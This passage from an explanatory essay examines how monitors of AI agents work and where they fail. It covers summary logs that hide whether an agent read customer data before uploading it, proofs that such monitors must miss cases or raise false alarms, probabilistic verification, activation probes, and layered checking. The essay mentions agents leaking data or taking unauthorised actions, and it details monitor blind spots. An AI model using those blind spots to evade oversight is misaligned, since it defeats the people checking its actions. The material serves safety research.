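| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe outcomes, but mainly by stopping nearly everything. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed percentages add up to 100, which suggests that each run was one or the other. If so, the strictest setting stopped about 87% of runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed, so the predictions separated dangerous runs from safe ones, but only moderately well. Warnings look more useful, because they beat stopping at θ = 0.5 on both measures.

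The other test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At θ = 0.3 the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave a warning before every violation, though in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At θ = 0.7 the longest warning came almost 39 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

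ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is that, given enough runs, the predicted probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true one, with a chosen confidence. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving models need 185 to 1,016, for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored. With 30 runs each, none of the tested models qualified. The guarantee also assumes that the symbolic states form a Markov chain, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say it doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

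### An upload alarm that never fires

Here is what that exclusion can mean. Suppose an agent's log shows only "working", "uploaded customer data" or "finished", and its full model has two kinds of working state:

| Present state | Working, data not read | Working, data read | Uploaded | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working, data not read | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Working, data read | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

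Every run starts with the data unread, and the agent spends five steps in that state on average. It then reads the data in half of all runs. These runs have another 3⅓ working steps on average, and each ends in an upload with probability 2/3. Across all runs, the expected number of working steps is therefore 6⅔, and the probability of an upload is one third.

An analyst who counts what follows the label "working" will therefore find an upload 5% of the time, a finish 10% of the time and more work 85% of the time. In the fitted chain, the probability h of ever uploading satisfies h = 0.85h + 0.05, so h = 1/3.

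| Basis for the forecast | Upload at the next step | Upload ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label "working", fitted chain | 5% | 1/3 |
| Truth before reading | 0% | 1/3 |
| Truth after reading | 20% | 2/3 |

The fitted chain exactly matches the overall share of runs with an upload. But an alarm set to fire when the forecast chance of an upload reaches 50% never fires, and one with a threshold below 1/3 fires at the first step of every run. No threshold on this forecast can separate dangerous runs from harmless ones, and collecting more logs only makes the 5% estimate more precise.

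Using the whole history of labels improves the forecast but doesn't fix the alarm. The longer the agent has been working, the more likely it is to have read the data, but this probability only approaches 1/2. The chance of an eventual upload therefore rises from 1/3 towards 1/2 without reaching it.

Adding one bit to the state, to record whether the agent has read the data, makes the model Markov. The alarm then fires as soon as the agent reads the data, on average 3⅓ steps before an upload. A third of the alarms are false, because a third of the runs in which the agent reads the data end without an upload.

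An analyst can easily overlook the missing bit, which is whether the agent has read the customer data, because the safety rule doesn't mention it. ProbGuard's algorithm takes its features from the rule, and a rule against uploading customer data might supply only "has uploaded". Partition refinement starts from that distinction, and its first round separates the states that can lead directly to an upload from those that can't. Here, that splits "working" by whether the agent has read the data. But refinement requires transition probabilities for the finer states, which the analyst can't get from a log that didn't record those states.

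### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which builds the states from the data and then tests whether a Markov chain fits. The procedure is as follows:

1. Turn each step of a run into a list of numbers. These can record the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code, or they can come from a model that converts text into numbers.
2. Group similar steps into clusters, which become the states. The program chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are.
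3. Count the moves between clusters, and from each cluster to final success or failure. Add 1 to every count and convert the counts to probabilities.
4. Compare this first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter.
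5. Compare the times at which successful runs first reach success with the times that the chain predicts. This first-passage test looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both tests. An accepted chain can give the probability of success within any number of steps, or an estimate of the effect of a small change such as adding a fallback tool.

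In simulations, the tests accepted all 30 sets of runs from first-order chains and rejected all 15 from second-order chains. The first-passage test on its own rejected none of those 15, so a model can reproduce the timing of success without capturing how the next step depends on the past.

A further test used simulated runs modelled on seven kinds of agent. TraceToChain fitted each chain to 200 runs and predicted the results of another 200. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. According to the paper, these runs came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, but not that logs of working agents behave like one. The states also group together situations that differ in memory, tools and context, according to the paper.

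Both tests would probably accept the bad model in the upload example. Every "working" step after the first follows another "working" step, so the last two labels contain no more information than the last one alone. A second-order model could find a difference if it counted the start of a run as a label. If finishing counts as success, the true and predicted distributions of finishing times differ by at most 5 percentage points. With 200 runs, about 133 would finish, and the gap would have to be about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level.

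Hidden differences between runs can also distort estimates of how often repeated attempts all succeed. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Its overall success rate is 1/2, so if five attempts were independent, all five would succeed with probability 1/32. When all five attempts are at the same task, the actual probability is 1/2. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that a shared hidden condition can never make the probability that every attempt succeeds lower than it would be if the attempts were independent, and suggests using the gap between the two probabilities as a warning sign.

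### Do a model's mistakes depend on its past?

A model's earlier answers can affect what it does next when they are in its context, but how much they do in practice is harder to establish. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a long series of reasoning questions in one conversation and a series of coding problems in another, with all earlier messages kept in context.

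Each conversation's record listed task types and right and wrong answers. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen condition persists from task to task and changes the chance of a right answer. The models had one to four hidden states, and the one-state model had no memory. They fitted the models to the first 70% of each record and tested them on the rest.

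In two of the four conversations, the one-state model predicted best. In the other two, Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding, the authors chose three states, but the improvement was tiny. The three-state model gave the whole test stretch only about 1.2 times as much probability as the one-state model for Claude, and about 1.3 times as much for GPT-5.2.

The three states fitted to Claude's reasoning look meaningful at first. They have success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each tends to last for many tasks. The model also gives a much wider uncertainty range for reliability than a model that treats answers as independent, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues take as a sign that assuming independence can make people overconfident.

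But their own checks weaken that argument. Shuffling the answers should destroy any real dependence on order, yet the range was 0.228 after shuffling and 0.218 before. In simulated data with no dependence, the three-state model still gave a range of 0.146, compared with 0.026 for the independent model. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting a more flexible model rather than from memory.

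Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say that the study isn't direct evidence about context building up in real use. It also isn't evidence against such effects, because a list of right and wrong answers is a very coarse summary. An earlier message could change what a model writes without changing how often it is right.

### Finer states and thinner data

Recording more can fix a label that leaves out something important, but each added distinction spreads the same data over more states. In the upload example, 30 runs contain about 200 working steps, of which about 50 come after the agent has read the data. The single label gives an estimate of 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The estimate for an agent that has read the data is less precise but far more useful, at 20% with a standard error of 5.7 points.

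If the analyst added five more yes-or-no features that split the data evenly, each of the resulting "has read" states would contain fewer than two steps. If those features were unrelated to uploads, the analyst would lose nearly all the precision for no benefit.

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this trade-off in a log of about 1.6 million events from a company's purchasing department, to study which decisions an AI agent could safely take over. The log came from people and ordinary software, not AI agents. Pal and Bhattacharya first defined each state by the current activity alone, then added details about the item, the order's value and whether a person or a computer was acting. For each definition, they counted the decisions for which the log had too few examples of the same action in the same state.

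| State includes | States | Decisions with under 200 examples | Decisions with under 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | 42 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Activity and item details | 190 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Activity, item details, value and type of actor | 668 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

Going from 42 states to 668 nearly quadrupled the share of decisions with fewer than 1,000 examples. (The paper's abstract gives a rise from 1.65% to 12.5%, but both figures are for the 668-state version, where 1.65% of decisions had fewer than 50 examples and 12.5% had fewer than 1,000.) Most decisions still had plenty of data because the log is very large. ProbGuard's 30 runs per model would be far too few for 668 states.

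Pal and Bhattacharya also simulated a simple agent that took the most common next action in each state, or passed the decision to a person if the state was rare, unpredictable or involved a lot of money. At one setting, the 668-state model predicted that the agent's choices would match the actual next action 67.5% of the time, and on later cases they matched 63.7%. The finer states therefore gave usable forecasts, but without the same test for the 42-state version, it is unclear whether the extra detail improved them.

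Counting examples shows only how much data there is. The label "working" in the upload example would pass any such check, since every run adds more examples of it. An analyst also has to check whether the situations that share a label lead to the same outcomes, which the count doesn't show.

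## What a monitor that sees only a summary can guarantee

A monitor watches a record of an agent's activity and decides whether to raise an alarm. In the upload example, a monitor that sees only the label "working" can't tell whether the agent has read the customer data. A more capable monitor given the same label couldn't tell either, because the label doesn't include that information. The same limit applies to any record that leaves out the property of concern.

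### One record, two situations

The argument has three premises:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on the summary.
2. Two possible full states, x and z, have the same summary.
3. x has the property of concern and z lacks it.

The monitor's rule m turns each summary into "alarm" or "no alarm". Since f(x) = f(z), we have m(f(x)) = m(f(z)). If this verdict is "alarm", it is a false alarm at z, and if it is "no alarm", the monitor misses x. So no monitor that sees only the summary can catch every case without raising false alarms.

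If every block contains either only states with the property or only states without it, a monitor that raises an alarm for exactly the blocks with the property is always right. Such a guarantee is therefore possible exactly when the property is a function of the summary.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its verdict, so making the monitor more intelligent or giving it more computing power doesn't help. Randomness doesn't help either. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability a when it sees the shared summary, it misses x with probability 1 − a and raises a false alarm at z with probability a, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

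In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make an argument of this kind about groups of AI agents that divide up a task. An auditor wants to know whether evidence supports each claim about the work, and whether another agent would do an assigned piece of it noticeably better. They show that the auditor can't determine either from the unlabeled pattern of interactions alone. Suppose one agent sends code to another, receives a test report and marks the work as finished. The pattern is the same whether the tests passed or failed, but the work is finished only if they passed.

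The argument shows that errors can happen but doesn't show that they are common. In the upload example, a quarter of the working steps come after the agent has read the data. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right about the other three quarters, but it misses every step after the read, and those are the steps that matter.

### Judging the present and forecasting the future

This limit is separate from failed closure, which concerns the summary's next value. In the Land of Oz, "nice or not" is closed, but a monitor that sees only this summary can't always determine whether it is snowing now. It always could from "snow or not", which isn't closed. A monitor may therefore be unable to judge the present from a closed summary, and may forecast badly from one that settles the present.

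Knowing the past can also help someone infer the current state without helping them forecast the summary. If they see only whether each day is nice, knowing that the Oz chain started in rain helps them judge whether it is raining now, but not whether tomorrow will be nice.

A monitor of AI agents usually has to judge what an agent has already done and predict what it will do next, for example whether it has read customer data and whether it will upload them. Even a perfect judgment about whether the agent has read the data leaves the upload uncertain.

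### Keeping the history

A monitor with a memory can base its verdict on the whole record of summaries so far. But that record is itself a summary of the path the system has taken. If two possible paths produce the same record and only one leads to a state with the property, the same proof applies.

How much the history helps depends on what the earlier summaries contained. If the log recorded the moment when the agent opened the customer file, the monitor needs to remember only that event, however long ago it happened. If every entry in the log is "working", the probability that the agent has read the data never exceeds one half, so a monitor that minimises its total errors would never raise an alarm.

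Keeping old records matters more when the agent discards them. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI runs checks on some of its internal agents at the end of each turn and at every compaction. If a check finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read transcripts from before and after compaction and discover, for example, that the monitored agent once had an instruction that is now missing from its context.

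### Recording more

If x and z have the same summary, a richer summary may separate them. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent's log as an abstraction whose designer chooses a vocabulary, the kinds of events to include. Two agents that are indistinguishable in that vocabulary satisfy the same properties expressed in it. For example, if the vocabulary covers only reading and sending emails, a check on the log won't detect an agent that leaks a password between reading an email and sending one.

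One remedy is to record where data came from. Barke and Murali list a rule that an agent must never send out a message derived from a confidential source. A monitor can check this rule if the log includes all the sources of each message, but not if it records only that a message was sent.

A monitor cannot check some properties even with a complete log of the run. For example, one rule requires an agent's output to be independent of content from a source that may be junk. Whether the agent followed this rule depends on what it would have done with different content, but the log records only what it did. Testing the rule requires rerunning the agent with different content, probably many times, because its output is partly random.

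Converting a run into a log can also be ambiguous. Suppose no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. A parent agent acquires a file and delegates work on it to a sub-agent. Barke and Murali point out that a log could record the parent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, and only one of these logs satisfies the rule. The monitor's verdict then depends on a choice made when designing the log.

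Zhang and colleagues propose a record with three linked parts: what the agents did, what work remains and who is responsible for it, and the evidence that connects the two. In their tests, this record was enough to identify every unsupported claim and poor assignment exactly. This result is limited because they define both kinds of defect in terms of the record. Whether the record can show that the work is correct still depends on how good the checks on the evidence are. Their more practical result is that a system that audited proposed changes and triggered repairs had better final performance than one that only observed the same full record, by 15.1 percentage points in controlled runs and 31.0 points with real language models.

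More information can make an actual monitor worse, though not the best possible monitor, which could ignore the additions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason, so this is a warning rather than a general finding. By contrast, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better across a broad set of tests than those that saw only actions. Developers therefore need to test a richer record with the monitor that will read it.

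Richer records may also reveal what people have good reasons to keep private. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could have helped, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

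### Raising an alarm whenever the record leaves doubt

A monitor can catch every case if false alarms are acceptable. It raises an alarm whenever at least one full state that fits the record has the property. In the upload example, it raises an alarm at the first working step of every run, because the log never rules out that the agent has read the data.

A monitor that sees only a summary raises fewer false alarms when fewer states are possible. If the agent runs in a sandbox with no access to customer data, it cannot have read that data, so the monitor no longer needs to raise an alarm when the label is "working". Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* argues, however, that such constraints assume developers can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the ones they can't.

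*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces "possible" with an upper limit on probability. In one example, an agent tries to send text to an outside service. The text depends on two earlier messages, and it must not be sent if either message refers to a certain company. A classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 that the messages do so. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately clears both and allows the text to be sent.

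The chance that at least one of the two messages refers to the company depends on how the messages are related. It is 0.59 if they are independent, 0.70 if at most one of them refers to it, and 0.45 if the second refers to it only when the first does. A monitor that doesn't know which case holds can use 0.70, the highest value consistent with the classifier, and block the action. If the true figure is 0.45, the monitor will have blocked an action that an exact calculation would have allowed.

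Real runs involve many more uncertain facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write rules for how sensitive content passes from one step to the next. For example, copying a file keeps the content, while a redaction tool removes it with some chance of failure. Finding the exact worst case means optimising over every combination of facts, and 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Their faster method tracks only the probabilities of the 30 single facts and their 435 pairs. Because it drops the other constraints from the optimisation, the risk it calculates can be higher than the exact worst case but never lower.

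This guarantees that if the calculated risk is at most the chosen threshold, the true risk is too, so the approximation misses no violations that an exact calculation would catch. But the monitor still allows actions with some risk. With a threshold of 1%, a thousand allowed actions could include ten violations on average. A threshold of zero would catch every violation that the model covers, but would also block any action with a calculated risk above zero.

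The guarantee also depends on the tools' failure rates, which an engineer can estimate from trials. If a redaction tool never fails in 300 trials, its failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The trials have to use documents like those the agent will encounter. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the failure rates, and leave it to others to validate this assumption.

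### Reading the model's activations

A monitor with access to the model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, as well as the log. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether these numbers contain the probabilities that an ideal forecaster would assign to hidden states.

Researchers gave six open models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Because they knew each process exactly, they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after every letter. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to recover this belief from the open models' activations, using 1,000 positions near the end of each string of 20,000 letters. On 4,000 other positions, the best probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the beliefs. Probes fitted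 to shuffled or random beliefs did very badly.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Targeted replacements kept the model's predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. For the mess3 family of processes, the belief and the probabilities of the next letter are linearly equivalent, so a probe can't show which of them the model represents. The other families were designed to separate the two.

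These results are encouraging for monitoring because they suggest that activations can contain information that a model's output doesn't reveal. In most cases, the activations contained enough information to make better predictions than the model did. But the study chose processes that the models could already predict well, and each string came from one fixed process. Nobody has a hidden Markov model of an agent at work from which to calculate the correct belief. To train a probe for unauthorised behaviour, researchers instead need examples that they already know to be authorised or unauthorised, and the probe may fail on cases unlike them.

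Even a perfect probe of a model's activations would give a monitor only a summary of the situation. The model computes its activations from its weights and its context, so two situations with the same context give the same activations. If a colleague has deleted a file and nothing in the context mentions it, the activations can't show that the file is gone. Activations still help a monitor whose log leaves out much of the context, or one that has all of it but can't work out what the model has inferred from it.

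### When closure is part of the definition

Some work on monitoring avoids failed closure by assuming a summary with exact dynamics of its own. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how far back a final test can reveal an error in a process with many stages, such as making a computer chip or reasoning towards an answer. For a chip wafer, the full state might be a set of sensor readings and the summary a quality grade. Emadi requires the grades to satisfy Kemeny and Snell's condition.

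Suppose a faulty early stage changes the distribution of grades. Each later stage mixes the grades further, leaving at most a fraction η of the difference, as measured by chi-squared divergence, so at most η^k remains after k stages. The number of final tests needed to detect the fault therefore grows exponentially with the number of later stages. With η = 0.85 and the starting difference in Emadi's example, testing 10,000 wafers at the end can detect faults at most about 47 stages back, and detecting earlier faults requires an inspection at an intermediate stage.

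Emadi calls lumpability "a modeling choice" and says that if a proposed set of grades fails the condition, one can add distinctions until it holds. This is always possible, since partition refinement at worst ends with the full state. But refinement can undermine the other assumption, that differences fade. Suppose wafers of the same grade come from different lots of material, and the lot affects later stages. Adding the lot to the grade may restore closure. But a wafer's lot never changes, so differences between lots don't fade, η for the finer summary is 1, and the exponential limit no longer applies.

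This is a realistic worry, because Emadi lists material lots, tool drift and types of defect among the differences that a grade hides. Emadi recommends estimating η from how often wafers move between grades at adjacent stages. An engineer can compute those frequencies whether or not the grades are closed, so they don't test that assumption. A better check is to compare wafers that have the same grade but different lots or sensor readings, and see whether their later grades differ.

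Emadi also covers grades that are only approximately closed. If the error per stage is at most δ, the bound on how much the final outcomes can differ increases by 2kδ over k stages. Emadi describes this increase as typically negligible and gives a 50-stage example with δ = 0.001, where it is 0.1. But near the 47-stage limit, the bound without the increase is only about 0.007. A few hundred wafers could be enough to detect a difference of 0.1, so even with this small error per stage, the theorem no longer rules out detecting the fault from final tests.

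For AI reasoning, Emadi's summary is the content of the steps so far, with different wordings of the same claim merged. Merging them assumes that wording has no effect on what comes next. A language model's next step depends on the exact text, so this assumption needs testing. One test is to have the model continue many times from each of two wordings of the same claim and compare the results.

### Summaries that preserve task success

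An agent can also work from a summary of its own history. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) looked for short summaries that keep a fixed agent about as successful as it is with its full history. A small program updates the summary after each action, and the agent never sees the older messages again. The researchers used a language model to propose changes to the program and kept those that worked well.

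On ten kinds of simulated tasks, the summaries cut the text that the agent had to read by up to 71% for household tasks and up to 57% for science tasks. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the summaries than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3), so there was no clear difference.

Chittepu and colleagues require only that the agent's success rate not fall much when it uses the summary, not that the summary be closed or the agent behave the same way. They prove that if the agent's action probabilities with the summary stay close to those with the full history, its success rate must stay close too. If both versions run side by side, they can end differently only if they choose different actions at some step, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the differences at each step. Similar success rates don't imply similar action probabilities, because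 an agent may succeed just as often by a different route. Requiring only similar success therefore allows shorter summaries.

A monitor may need to detect exactly the differences that this criterion leaves out. For example, a tool may return a notice midway through a task that a folder is confidential. If the summary omits this notice, the agent could open the folder more often while its success rate stays the same or even rises. Developers could count such violations as failures, but only if the scoring can detect them.

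Such a summary does help with monitoring, because the agent chooses each action from the summary and the task instructions alone. A monitor that records both has the model's entire input, which is much shorter than a full history, and anyone can read the program that updates the summary. As with activations, this input shows what information the model had, but not the true state of its environment.

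### Monitorability and its costs

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The indistinguishability argument gives a yes-or-no answer for one property and one record, but monitorability is a matter of degree because monitors also make avoidable mistakes and ambiguous cases may be common or rare. A detection rate from one set of tests therefore applies to the monitor, record and mix of cases tested.

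The primer describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models, some faster than the team had expected.

Better monitoring also takes money and attention. The Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one step in 10,000 is a violation, a monitor that catches every violation and flags 1% of the other steps produces about 100 false alarms for each real one.

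According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's system limits the compute it needs by checking in layers. Most activity is first checked by probes of the model's activations, which take little compute and are set to catch as much as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. AI reviewers, which take more compute, then examine what the probes flag and a random 5% of what they pass. The random sample will miss most of the violations that get past the probes, but it lets OpenAI estimate how many there are. If the reviewers found three violations in the sample, OpenAI could estimate about 60 in all the activity that the probes had passed, assuming that the reviewers recognise the violations they see.
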